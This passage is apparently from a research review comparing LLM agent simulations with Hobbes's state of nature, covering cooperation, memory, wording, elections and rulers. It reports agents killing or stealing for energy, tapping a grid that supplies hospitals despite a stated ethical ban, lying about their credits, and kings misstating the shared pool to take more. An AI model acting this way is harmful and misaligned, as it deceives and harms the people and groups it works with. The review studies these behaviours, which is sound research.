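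Across all these variations, Dai and colleagues report that 62.5% of the parameters before a commonwealth, and 67.5% during one, had correlations below 0.1 with every measure of behaviour. These figures probably count pairs of one parameter and one measure, since 62.5% is not a possible share of the six parameters they list. The effects were generally smaller once a commonwealth existed. They take this as a sign that a common power makes behaviour more uniform, but the rules ensure some of that uniformity, since subordinates cannot refuse their superior.

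Finally, they tried several prompt designs and concluded that the description of the agents' desires and instructions shapes the agents' decisions. This is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that the model responds little to wording. Their memory results also point to a strong effect of wording, since they explain the reluctance of forgetful agents by an instruction in the prompt not to give in easily.

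### Conflicting claims and small samples

Dai and colleagues judge each variation by three benchmarks, which are that the agents start out in conflict, form a commonwealth, and are more peaceful afterwards. They state that all three held in every run in which they varied the traits, the population or the memory depth. Elsewhere they say that agents with a one-day memory did not form a commonwealth, but they also give the average time those agents took to form one. These statements cannot all be true of the same runs. Perhaps some runs produced a commonwealth and others had not done so when they stopped, in which case an average over the successful runs would understate the delay. Some runs also ended early because the prompt became too long for the model, which could make a slow run look like a failed one.

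Sampling is not among the settings in which Dai and colleagues claim the benchmarks held. Low top-p sometimes prevented a commonwealth from forming, so the result is robust to only some of the changes they made.

Three runs per setting can reveal large effects but not small ones. If a setting led to a commonwealth only half the time, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all three runs produced one. Averages over so few runs are also unreliable. If runs with identical settings typically differed from their average by ten days, a 15-day gap between the four standard runs and three altered ones, like the gap between 21 and 36 days, would arise by chance about one time in 20. The delay from 21 days to more than 90 is too large to be explained by such chance variation.

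### Later experiments on memory

Newer experiments have found that longer memories often make language-model agents less cooperative. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, with copies of the same model playing each other for up to 500 rounds. The agents could see anywhere from none to the last 80 rounds, and each setting had three runs. Agents with no history mostly refused to cooperate, and one or two rounds of history usually made them much more cooperative. With longer histories, cooperation fell in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game and stayed at 95% or higher in the other ten. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, cooperated 92% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma when it could see two rounds and 21% when it could see 80.

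Liu and colleagues then tested whether the length of the history or its content caused the decline. In a game about trust, they kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced all except the latest two with invented rounds in which both sides had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models, so the decline came from what the agents remembered and not simply from the length of the text.

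Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki (2026), in *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors*, found a similar effect in a larger group. They placed 100 agents running Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a plane where each could move and play the prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours. An agent could remember up to three past encounters with each neighbour. In most runs the prompt also gave each agent scores for five personality traits. The table shows how often the agents cooperated.

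| Encounters remembered per neighbour | With personality scores | Without personality scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| 1 | 26.0% | 83.4% |
| 2 | 13.9% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 50.9% |

The figures with personality scores come from ten runs per setting, and those without come from three. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that agents with distrustful personalities defect early, and that memory then spreads the distrust. They also found that the sentences in which agents explained their choices by referring to the past became more negative in tone as memory grew, even in the first 30 steps, before cooperation had settled at its final level.

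These results seem to contradict those of Dai and colleagues, whose agents reached peace sooner when they remembered more. Remembered harm makes agents defensive in all three experiments, and the difference probably lies in how they can defend themselves. In the repeated games, a wary agent can only stop cooperating or, in Hishiki and colleagues' world, move away, and refusing to cooperate gives the other side a bad experience to remember. In Dai and colleagues' simulation, the agent can also concede, and the program turns the concession into a permanent bond.

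The personality scores in Hishiki and colleagues' experiment had a clearer effect than the trait numbers in Dai and colleagues' experiment. Agreeableness correlated with cooperation (0.55), and extraversion correlated with the distance an agent moved (0.58). Hishiki and colleagues kept every score between 0 and 1 and explained in the prompt that 0.5 was the human average. So a language model can respond to numerical traits, at least when the numbers fit the scale, although the two experiments also used different models.

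Liu and colleagues also compared agents that wrote out their reasoning before choosing with agents that gave only a choice. Written reasoning often made the decline in cooperation worse. In the most extreme case, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B with 80 rounds of history cooperated every time without written reasoning, but only 6.9% of the time when it had to reason first. Liu and colleagues think that written reasoning gives agents room to list past betrayals, which makes retaliation easier to justify.

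### Later experiments on wording

Researchers test the effect of wording by changing a game's description while keeping its payoffs the same. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes two such versions of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The neutral version offers a choice between cooperating and defecting, while the moral version offers a choice between cooperating fairly and exploiting the other person for personal gain. Dai and colleagues' term "rob" is closer to the moral wording.

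Changing how a game is described can have a large effect on cooperation. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compares describing a game as business with describing it as sharing between friends, across three models and four games. Cooperation was about 31 percentage points higher with the friendly description, even after a cautious downward adjustment. This figure is only approximate because it comes from reconstructed results of earlier experiments, not new runs.

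GPT-3.5, which Dai and colleagues used, seems particularly sensitive to this kind of change. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Lorè and Heydari (2023) found that the model showed little ability to reason abstractly about a game and responded strongly to the story around it, such as whether the other player was a diplomatic partner or a casual friend. The weak effect of aggressiveness and covetousness is therefore less likely to reflect a general insensitivity to wording.

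In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), the prompt included a suggested choice in two social dilemmas. Models followed the suggestion much more when it was worded as an instruction than as a permission, and this wording made more difference than the choice of model. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested five models in a game with all payoffs multiplied by the same factor, from 0.01 to 1,000. Scaling leaves the strategic problem unchanged, but cooperation still shifted, by an amount that depended on the language of the prompt. The Arabic and Chinese prompts also described the goal differently, so language may not be the only cause. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), models played a ten-round game in which players pay into a common fund, and cooperation often fell faster with Vietnamese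 prompts than with English ones.

Some changes of wording have little effect. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) rewrote a common-fund game as a community project. Llama-3.3-70B gave an average of 18.79 of its 20 tokens under the new wording and 18.71 under the original. OpenAI's o1-mini gave somewhat more under the new wording, but still much less than Llama. The rewritten game was run only once, so the comparison could have missed a moderate effect.

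Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, varied the agents' starting values, not the description of the game. Their agents shared a stock of fish and began with either an altruistic rule, such as preserving the lake for future generations, or a selfish one, such as catching as much as possible while fish were abundant. They ran each combination of model, starting values and environment ten times. Overall, the mix of starting values explained only about 2% of the variation in how long the groups survived, but when fish were scarce its effect depended on the model. Groups using larger models lasted longer with altruistic rules, while those using smaller models collapsed early whatever their rules.

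A search found no replication of Dai and colleagues' experiment with another model, so it is unclear how much of their result depends on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

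## Whether agents raid when no prompt tells them to, and how models differ

Hobbes expected equals who compete for scarce goods to end up at war unless a common power restrains them. The GPT-3.5 agents in Dai and colleagues' experiment raided one another, but their prompt directed any agent with less than one unit of food to rob next, so the raids are poor evidence of what a model does without such an instruction. Three later studies let agents do harm without instructing them to, and each tested several models in the same world. Some models attacked or stole readily, while others almost never did.

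### Killing for energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put agents in a world similar to Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation in which simple programs compete for food on a grid. An agent uses one unit of energy per step to stay still and two to move. It gains 50 units from each food source it reaches, and dies when its energy runs out. It can also give energy to a nearby agent, use 150 units to produce offspring, or attack a neighbour, killing it and taking its energy. The prompt gives the victim no way to resist, so any agent can kill any other, which makes them more equal than Hobbes claimed people are.

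The prompt tells agents that they will die without energy and that they can "attack and kill" others to get it, but it sets no goal, such as surviving or competing. A model may take the mention of an option as a suggestion to use it. Masumori and Ikegami saw similar behaviour in preliminary tests with milder wording, but a prompt has to mention attacks in some way for agents to make them.

In a world with food, three models behaved differently over 1,000 steps. GPT-4o agents shared energy often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents shared less in periods when they attacked more. GPT-4.1-mini agents often tried to reproduce, shared little and did not attack. When the food lay in two rich patches, the GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down once they had plenty of energy, while GPT-4o agents went on exploring.

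Masumori and Ikegami then removed the food. They put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each, enough for about 20 steps if an agent stays still. Killing the other agent roughly doubles that, but only postpones death. The agents aren't told that no food will arrive. The table shows the percentage of trials in which agents attacked or gave energy away, first with the standard prompt and then with one added sentence, "You are a player in a simulation game."

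| Model | Attacked | Gave energy | Attacked ("game") | Gave energy ("game") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 0 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 83.3 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 16.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Five of the eight models never attacked, even when close to death. In many trials the two agents searched for food together until both died. Some attackers announced their attacks beforehand, and one told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack."

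Masumori and Ikegami don't state the number of trials, but their percentages and standard deviations fit six for each model and prompt. GPT-4o therefore attacked in five of six trials. With so few trials, seeing no attacks is weak evidence that a model is peaceful, since a model that attacks a quarter of the time would still have an 18% chance of never attacking in six trials.

GPT-4o attacked less when an added sentence presented the scenario as a game. The paper interprets this as a sign that the model's aggression reflects a genuine survival instinct, because it fell when the danger was only pretend. But if the sentence had no effect, a gap this large would still arise by chance about 8% of the time. The sentence had no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the paper's text describes the opposite of what its table reports.

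Another of their experiments weakens the case for a general survival instinct. They told an agent to fetch a treasure within 20 steps, and in some trials the only path crossed poison that the prompt described as lethal. GPT-4o obeyed every time when the path was safe but only a third of the time when it was poisonous, which fits its readiness to kill for energy. Gemini 2.5 Pro had attacked in half of its trials, yet it walked into the poison every time. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which gave its energy away, refused in two-thirds of the trials. The order to fetch the treasure may have outweighed caution in some models, but the models that attacked for energy were not consistently the ones that avoided the poison.

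### Taking power from hospitals

*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) tests whether agents keep an unenforced rule that protects outsiders. Four agents running the same model each need one unit of power per turn to survive for 13 turns. They can draw up to five units at a time from a shared battery, or ten from a forbidden grid. The prompt states that the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and that using it harms people and is a major ethical violation, but agents are not punished for using it. Agents can talk, and can transfer power to one another if they meet at a table, but they cannot attack one another.

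Mohammadi and Yavari call their prompt neutral, but it tells each agent that its "primary goal is to survive" and warns against getting stuck in long negotiations. They ran each of eleven models ten times in each of three conditions, which differed in how much power the agents had at the start. An agent needs 12.5 units to last the whole game. Under scarcity, each of the four agents starts with 10 units and the battery holds another 10, so all four can survive if they split the battery equally. In the other two conditions, each agent starts with 15 or 30 units and can survive by doing nothing. The table gives the average number of times the four agents together tapped the grid, out of 52 turns, and the percentage of agents that survived under scarcity.

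| Model | Taps, 30 units each | Taps, 15 units each | Taps, 10 units each | Survived with 10 units (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.7 | 34.3 | 36.0 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 26.6 | 30.8 | 34.2 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.7 | 27.6 | 31.3 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 18.0 | 23.2 | 21.0 | 97.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12.2 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.9 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 92.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 67.5 |
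| Mistral Nemo | 4.8 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.9 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 45 |

Scarcity made a statistically significant difference to five of the eleven models, but the choice of model mattered much more. Need also explains very little of the tapping. Even under scarcity, four taps, one by each agent, would have been more than enough. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36 taps, which brought in 360 units for a group that needed 50 and already had 40.

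Some of this excess seems to come from bad arithmetic. In one transcript, a Gemini 2.0 Flash agent on turn 5 described its 16 units as "dangerously low", though it needed at most nine of them to reach the end. It then tapped the grid, and so did the other three agents. Hobbes thought people in the state of nature would keep gathering power because they could never be sure they had enough. These agents, by contrast, knew exactly how long they had to last and had no neighbour who could rob them.

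The models that obeyed the rule often still competed. Claude 3.5 Haiku's agents hardly ever touched the grid, but fewer than half of them survived under scarcity. Together they gathered almost exactly as much power as the battery held, which would have kept all of them alive if they had shared it equally. This fits a rush in which two agents take five units each and leave the other two with none. Claude 3.5 Haiku's agents never transferred power to one another in any condition, and transfers were rare for every model.

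Mohammadi and Yavari added a message after each tap that described the agent as feeling strong guilt, and another after cooperation that described satisfaction. Under scarcity, taps fell from 36.0 to 8.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 31.3 to 6.9 for Qwen 2.5 72B. Putting similar sentences in the opening prompt reduced taps almost as much for Gemini (to 8.5) but much less for Qwen (to 20.8). So the rates in the table describe each model's response to one particular prompt, and they could change a great deal under another.

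### Five towns with the same laws

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) watched agents for much longer, in a place that already had laws. They work for Emergence AI, which *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) describes as an enterprise AI startup. The company sells agent systems, so it has a commercial interest in how safe people think agents are.

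Five simulated towns ran for 15 days each, with ten agents per town. Four towns each used a single model for all their agents, and the fifth used a mixture. Agents lose energy constantly and die if it reaches zero. They need credits to recharge. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its achievements to the other agents, who vote on who deserves a grant.

Agents can choose from more than 120 actions, including punching another agent, stealing all of its credits up to ten, and setting fire to a building, which closes it for four hours. None of these kills anyone directly. Agents die only if they run out of energy or the others vote to remove them, although a theft can leave a victim unable to pay for energy.

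Every town starts with a constitution of five articles, mostly about civic participation, contribution and the currency. Agents can amend it with the support of 70% of the population. The prohibitions on crime appear in the prompt and in the descriptions of the actions. Agents can file complaints at a police station and vote to punish an offender. A program carries out the punishments they approve but never acts on its own, so enforcement depends on the agents' willingness to use these procedures.

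The prompt also gives agents some reasons to break the law. Each agent has an "influence" score, which rises when others accept its proposals, when it publishes good writing, or when it asserts "social dominance" by punching or intimidating someone. The same passage warns that physical violence is criminal. Some roles also encourage misconduct. The "conflict mediator" has the job of manufacturing conflict, including by physical confrontation, and the prompt tells the intelligence specialist to take what it can.

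The results below come from one run of each town, which Akkil and colleagues chose from several as representative. They don't say how many runs they did, but they report that the numbers varied between runs and the general outcome did not. The crime totals count successful punches, thefts and arsons, and come from Emergence AI's web post *Emergence World*.

| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Verified lies |
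|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 12 |

The Claude agents passed a dozen measures on the first day, including a tax on inactivity and a rule that public research claims must be testable. Over the whole run they cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour, and added 32 articles to the constitution. Akkil and colleagues regard an approval rate above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping. Simpler studies, in which agents vote on how to share a fishery, make it easier to judge whether such law-making can hold a group together.

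The Claude town had no crime, but it had the most verified lies, so its agents could not always trust one another's word. Typically an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits left and was about to shut down, when the town's records showed that it had some. Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, search every recorded action for lies, then checked what it flagged against the records. They set aside 11 more false statements that agents had made as part of experiments they had announced. The 29 flagged statements came from only about six episodes, because a lie told to five neighbours counts as five.

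In the Grok town, one agent punched another in the first hours and the victim immediately hit back. By the end of the first day, five agents had committed offences. The Grok and Gemini towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day, and crimes made up 4.6% of all actions in the Grok town and 5.3% in the Gemini town. Crime in the Gemini town was still rising when the run ended. Every Grok agent was dead in about four days, while every Gemini agent survived all 15 days.

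The GPT-5 mini agents also died, after only two crimes. They cast no votes, and according to Emergence AI they failed to take the actions they needed to stay alive. Survival in these towns thus depended much more on earning credits and recharging than on the level of crime. Hobbes linked violence to early death partly because nobody works when others are likely to take the proceeds, but the Gemini agents evidently worked enough to survive despite hundreds of crimes.

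### Peaceful agents among violent ones

In the mixed town, three agents ran Gemini, three ran Grok, two ran Claude and two ran GPT-5 mini. The crime counts for this town are inconsistent. Emergence AI reports 352 crimes in total, while the crimes Akkil and colleagues list by agent add up to 237. They also attribute 28 arsons to one agent, Flora, in one place and 56 in another.

By their list, two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the 237 crimes, or 91%. The third Gemini agent, Anchor, committed only three, even though it was the conflict mediator. Crimes made up 0.4% of the Grok agents' actions, compared with 4.6% in their own town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a mostly law-abiding population restrained them. The mixture also changed which models had which roles, since Gemini ran the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, two of the first agents to fight in the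 Grok town. Roles cannot be the whole explanation, because the risk researcher, Kade, committed crimes in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok and 0.07% when it ran on Claude.

Kade committed no crimes in the Claude town. In the mixed town, Flora burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice, and on day 10 Kade threatened Flora and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only offences in 4,122 actions, and the other Claude agent committed none. Akkil and colleagues call this "normative drift", meaning that agents take on the norms of those around them. But nobody burned down Kade's home in the Claude town, so Kade may have been just as ready to retaliate there but had no reason to.

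Crime in the mixed town eventually levelled off. Akkil and colleagues think some restraint may have emerged among the agents, but Emergence AI also reports that seven of the ten had died by then, which is a simpler explanation. One agent, Mira, cast the deciding vote for its own removal and wrote in its diary that this was "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Hobbes, who thought people could never give up the right to resist their own death, would not have expected a subject to vote for it.

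### War, scarcity and law

In all three studies, changing only the model changed whether there was a war. Scarcity and equal power were therefore not enough to cause one among these agents, and the outcome depended on how each model tended to respond. This supports readings of Hobbes that trace the war to particular passions, against those that say the situation alone would make rational people fight. But language models are not people, and a peaceful model doesn't refute Hobbes's claims about human beings any more than his peaceful bees and ants do.

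The peace of the Claude town is an even weaker objection to Hobbes, because its agents never lived in a state of nature. They had laws from the first day and could vote to punish or remove anyone who broke them, which is a kind of common power. But the other towns had the same laws and powers, and these did not stop the crime in the Gemini town. Hobbes could easily explain this failure, since a law enforced by the people it restrains gives them little assurance that others will obey it. He would have more trouble explaining why the same arrangement was enough for the Claude agents.

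The war in the Gemini town never ended in submission to a ruler, but this need not contradict Hobbes either, because an agent in these worlds cannot surrender to another in return for protection, as a robbed agent can in Dai and colleagues' experiment. In Masumori and Ikegami's world, an attacker kills its victim and so gains no subject. The agents in the towns could have voted to give one of themselves authority, but Akkil and colleagues describe no ruler in any town. Their results show that a conflict can go on for two weeks without producing a sovereign when conquest cannot win an agent followers.

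The mixed town comes closest to Gregory Kavka's version of the state of nature, in which a few people who enjoy domination frighten moderates into striking first. Two of the town's ten agents committed most of the crimes, and the other eight committed only 21 in total. Fear did not spread as Kavka's argument would predict, perhaps because a victim lost credits or a building and could recover. Moderates have a much stronger reason to strike first if the first blow may kill them.

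### Training as a possible cause

Masumori and Ikegami attribute the attacks to pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict human writing, before companies train it to follow instructions and avoid harmful behaviour. They argue that human writing is full of reasoning about survival, which models absorb. Mohammadi and Yavari think that differences in architecture and training data probably explain why some models broke the rule so much more often than others. Neither pair tested its explanation.

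Pre-training alone cannot easily explain the pattern, because all of these models learned from large collections of human text but most never attacked in the two-agent trials. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 made no attacks, although Masumori and Ikegami class them among the larger models and also suggest that larger models are more aggressive. Size did not predict tapping either. Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 3.3 70B are nearly the same size, but under scarcity Qwen tapped the grid almost six times as often.

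Differences between companies are more suggestive. Anthropic's Claude models committed almost no violent or forbidden acts in any of the three studies, which together tested three versions of Claude. Most of Google's Gemini models attacked, stole or tapped the grid often, but Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B hardly ever did. Akkil and colleagues tested cheaper models rather than each company's best, and they warn against using their results to rank the models.

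Mohammadi and Yavari's results include a comparison, which they don't discuss, that comes close to testing the effect of later training. DeepSeek made its 70B model by further training Llama 3.3 70B on the written reasoning of a stronger model, so the two share their architecture and pre-training. Llama tapped the grid about five times a run in every condition, and the DeepSeek model tapped it between 18 and 23 times. This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that written reasoning often made agents less cooperative. But the extra training changed both what the model had learned and how much it reasons before it acts, so we can't tell from this comparison which change made it more willing to break the rule.

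## Elected leaders, imposed rulers and laws the agents write

Dai and colleagues' agents could establish an authority only by conceding to a robber, although Hobbes thought a commonwealth could also begin when people agree with one another on a ruler. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 try other routes. In one, agents elect a leader, and in another the experimenter appoints a king. Others let agents write laws, sign contracts or pay to punish one another. Agents in these studies cannot raid each other's stores. They mostly compete over how much each takes from a shared stock, or how little each contributes to one.

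### A lake that anyone can empty

Three of the studies adapt GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). GovSim gives a group of language-model agents a common-pool resource, a shared stock that collapses if overused. In the fishing version, the resource is a lake that can hold 100 tons of fish. Each month every agent privately decides how much to catch, the agents talk, and the remaining fish double in number, up to the 100-ton limit. The group can catch 50 tons a month indefinitely. If it catches 60 tons a month, the stock recovers to only 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second, and the agents empty the lake in the third.

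All the agents in GovSim have the same rights, and none can make another catch less. According to Borah's summary of the results, only a small fraction of models kept the fish stock alive, and most failures came from not reasoning about the long-term effects of a catch.

### Electing a leader

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) adds elections to the lake scenario. Its simulation, AgentElect, has eight agents in most runs and 20 in others, and lasts at most six fishing cycles. The fish multiply by a random factor between one and three in each cycle. Four agents are candidates and the rest are voters. At the start of a cycle, every candidate writes a plan for managing the lake. The voters read the plans in random order, and the candidate with the most votes leads until the next election.

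The winner opens the discussion and is the only agent that sees how much each agent caught. It reports the catches to the others and can misreport them. Its plan appears in every agent's prompt, but each agent still decides for itself how much to fish.

The prompts give each candidate one of four characters, which it must keep secret. An altruistic candidate sacrifices its own catch for the group, and a prosocial one wants itself and the others to do well. An individualistic candidate cares only about its own catch, while a competitive one also wants the others to do worse. Faulkner and colleagues compared groups that elected a leader with leaderless groups and with groups under a permanent leader appointed by the researchers. They told agents to be honest in half of the runs, and allowed them to conceal their reasoning and manipulate information in the other half. The table gives averages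 for each setting.

| Model, number of agents, prompt | Cycles survived, no leader | Cycles survived, elected leader | Cycles survived, appointed prosocial leader | Total catch in tons, no leader | Total catch in tons, elected leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 8, honest | 1.9 | 4.5 | 5.8 | 118 | 179 |
| GPT-4o, 8, deceptive | 1.9 | 4.1 | 5.2 | 118 | 168 |
| GPT-4.1, 8, honest | 3.5 | 5.4 | 6.0 | 153 | 178 |
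| GPT-4.1, 8, deceptive | 3.4 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 127 | 133 |
| GPT-4.1, 20, honest | 1.0 | 5.6 | 6.0 | 100 | 161 |
| GPT-4.1, 20, deceptive | 1.0 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 100 | 134 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, honest | 5.9 | 5.7 | 6.0 | 114 | 213 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8, deceptive | 5.2 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 129 | 206 |

Elections extended the lake's survival most where leaderless groups did worst. Twenty GPT-4.1 agents without a leader emptied the lake in the first cycle of every run, but with elections and honest prompts they lasted almost to the end. Elections did not help groups of eight GPT-4.1 agents that were allowed to deceive. For Gemini 2.5 Flash agents, elections increased the catch. With honest prompts, leaderless groups kept the lake alive in nine runs out of ten but caught only about 19 tons a cycle, when a full lake could supply about 50. Groups with an elected leader caught nearly twice as much in total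 without putting the lake at greater risk.

Faulkner and colleagues report that elected leadership raised the total catch by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6% compared with having no leader. Averaging the eight settings in the table gives smaller but still large gains of about 43% and 58%.

Voters mostly chose well. In groups with one candidate of each character, the prosocial and altruistic candidates received between three and four votes per cycle, and competitive candidates often received none. Still, an appointed prosocial leader kept fish in the lake longer than elected leaders did in all eight settings. Elections did avoid the worst leaders. An appointed competitive leader caught between 23 and 65 tons a cycle for itself, and in six of the eight settings its group emptied the lake in the first cycle of every run. With GPT-4o and honest prompts, such a leader took 35 tons a cycle, while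 a competitive candidate in a group of mixed characters that held elections took about 11.

It is harder to say how much of the gain came from voting. Leaderless groups had only agents with no special character, while electing groups included four characters, some of whom caught very little. Altruistic candidates running on GPT-4.1 took about two tons a cycle, when an equal share of the sustainable catch was just over six. Their restraint helps the lake whether or not they are elected. Faulkner and colleagues did not run the obvious check, a group with the same four characters and a leader chosen by lottery.

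### A king over the pool

Borah studied imposed rulers. The simulation, SovSim, extends the one-round "bosses and kings" games that Cox and colleagues ran with human volunteers to as many as 12 rounds. Four agents, all running the same model, share a pool that starts at $120. Each round, an agent can take up to $30. If at least $12 remains, the pool then doubles, up to a maximum of $120. Otherwise it collapses and the game ends. An agent earns $1 for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of whatever the group leaves in the pool. If all four agents take $15 each round, the pool always refills to $120.

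In the simplest condition, the agents are equals who choose at the same time. In the second, three workers choose first, and a boss, who can also take up to $30, sees their choices before deciding. In the third, the last to choose is a king who can take everything the three peasants have left. In the fourth, the king can also lie, because only he sees the size of the pool and the peasants know only what he announces. Borah ran each condition five times with each of eleven models and gives the fullest results for six. The table shows how many of the five runs ended in collapse.

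| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| o3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| o4-mini | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All six (out of 30) | 3 | 16 | 23 | 26 |

Across all eleven models, the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds fell by 34.5% under a boss, 72.7% under a king and 87.3% under a king who could lie. Two of the other five models did as well as GPT-4o under one kind of king. Gemini 3.1 Flash survived every run under an honest king, and DeepSeek-V3.2 survived three of five under a king who could lie.

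Unlike the human kings in Cox and colleagues' games, Borah's kings had up to eleven more rounds to come, so they had the same reason for restraint as Olson's stationary bandit, but most did not hold back. GPT-4o-mini kings took $72.60 on average in the first round, about 96% of what the peasants had left. The pool collapsed at once, and each king earned about $25. If all four agents had taken $15 a round, the king would have earned $20 in every round, or $240 over the whole game. Llama-3.3-70B kings took $60 in the first round, while GPT-4o kings took $17.40, close to the human average of $18.16. In the runs that Borah traces in detail, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the last round, when restraint could no longer increase their earnings, and then took a large share.

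Ignorance of the rules does not explain the plunder. When Borah tested the six models with separate questions, each preferred a sustainable strategy to immediate plunder at least 92% of the time. GPT-4o-mini always picked a sustainable catch when asked for one.

Borah concludes that the most powerful agent largely determines what happens to the pool. Across the eleven models, the larger the share a ruler took each round, the sooner the pool collapsed, with a correlation of −0.86. Part of that correlation follows from the rules of the game, since a king who takes almost everything ends the game in that round. The peasants also run on the same model as their king, so if the model is greedy, both the king and the peasants are. With o4-mini, the peasants took more than a sustainable share in every decision under a king, and the pool collapsed in three of five runs even among equals. Putting one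 model's king over another model's peasants would separate the king's effect from the peasants', but Borah did not mix models.

Allowing kings to lie made things worse, though less than allowing them to take everything. Across the six models, kings misstated the pool in 108 of 115 rounds. Most understated it, which should make peasants cautious and leave more for the king. Even o3's kings, who were otherwise restrained, lied in about nine out of ten rounds.

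A model told that it is a king may simply act like the kings in its training text. To test this, Borah repeated the king condition with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, calling the king "Agent D" and a peasant "Agent A". GPT-4o still sustained the pool in all five runs, and GPT-4o-mini still emptied it in about one round. At least for these two models, what mattered in this game was the power to move last and take everything, not the title.

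### Laws written as programs

The laws in Emergence World's towns depended on agents to file complaints and vote for punishments. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, removed that dependence by letting agents write laws as short programs that the simulation executes. In this version of GovSim, called GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents share the lake for up to 12 rounds. Each needs seven units of fish a round. An agent that catches less draws on its savings, and it leaves the game permanently if they run out.

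After each harvest the agents talk, and each may propose one law. A law can cap catches, fine those who exceed the cap, move fish between the agents' accounts and a common treasury, or remove an agent from the group. The program tests each law on a copy of the world. It returns faulty laws to the agent that wrote them for repair, up to twice, and rejects any that create fish from nothing. Voters then see a summary of the law and a preview of its immediate effects. If a majority approves, the law runs again in every later round.

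Rehm tested this in three lakes. The first can supply 50 units a round, and the five agents need 35. The second shrinks until it can supply only 32.5, so the agents can just survive if they save in the early rounds. The third shrinks until it can supply only 28, enough for four agents, so one must leave or starve unless they have built up a stock from outside the lake. Eight models played each lake five times with laws and five times without, for 40 runs per lake under each condition.

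In the abundant lake, the share of groups that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving rose from 52.5% without laws to 75% with them. If laws had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3.5% of the time. But Rehm ran six such comparisons, and correcting for that raises the probability to 21%, so the evidence that laws helped is only suggestive. Five of the eight models did better with laws, and one, Mistral Small 4, did worse.

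The benefit disappeared when fish were scarce. In the second lake, two groups in 40 survived without starvation, both with laws and without them. In the third, one group survived this way with laws and none without.

The agents did propose removing members. Rehm counted 2,171 proposals in the standard runs across the three lakes. Almost half were catch caps, and about 35% of those passed. About 17% were laws whose preview named an agent for removal, and only 1.6% of those passed. In the third lake, most of these removal proposals named two or more agents, often including the proposer. Agents that such a law would remove voted for it 6% of the time, and those it would spare voted for it only 18% of the time. Only one law removing several members passed. It removed four agents, including its proposer, and three of the four voted for it. That group was the only one in the third lake to reach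 the end without starvation.

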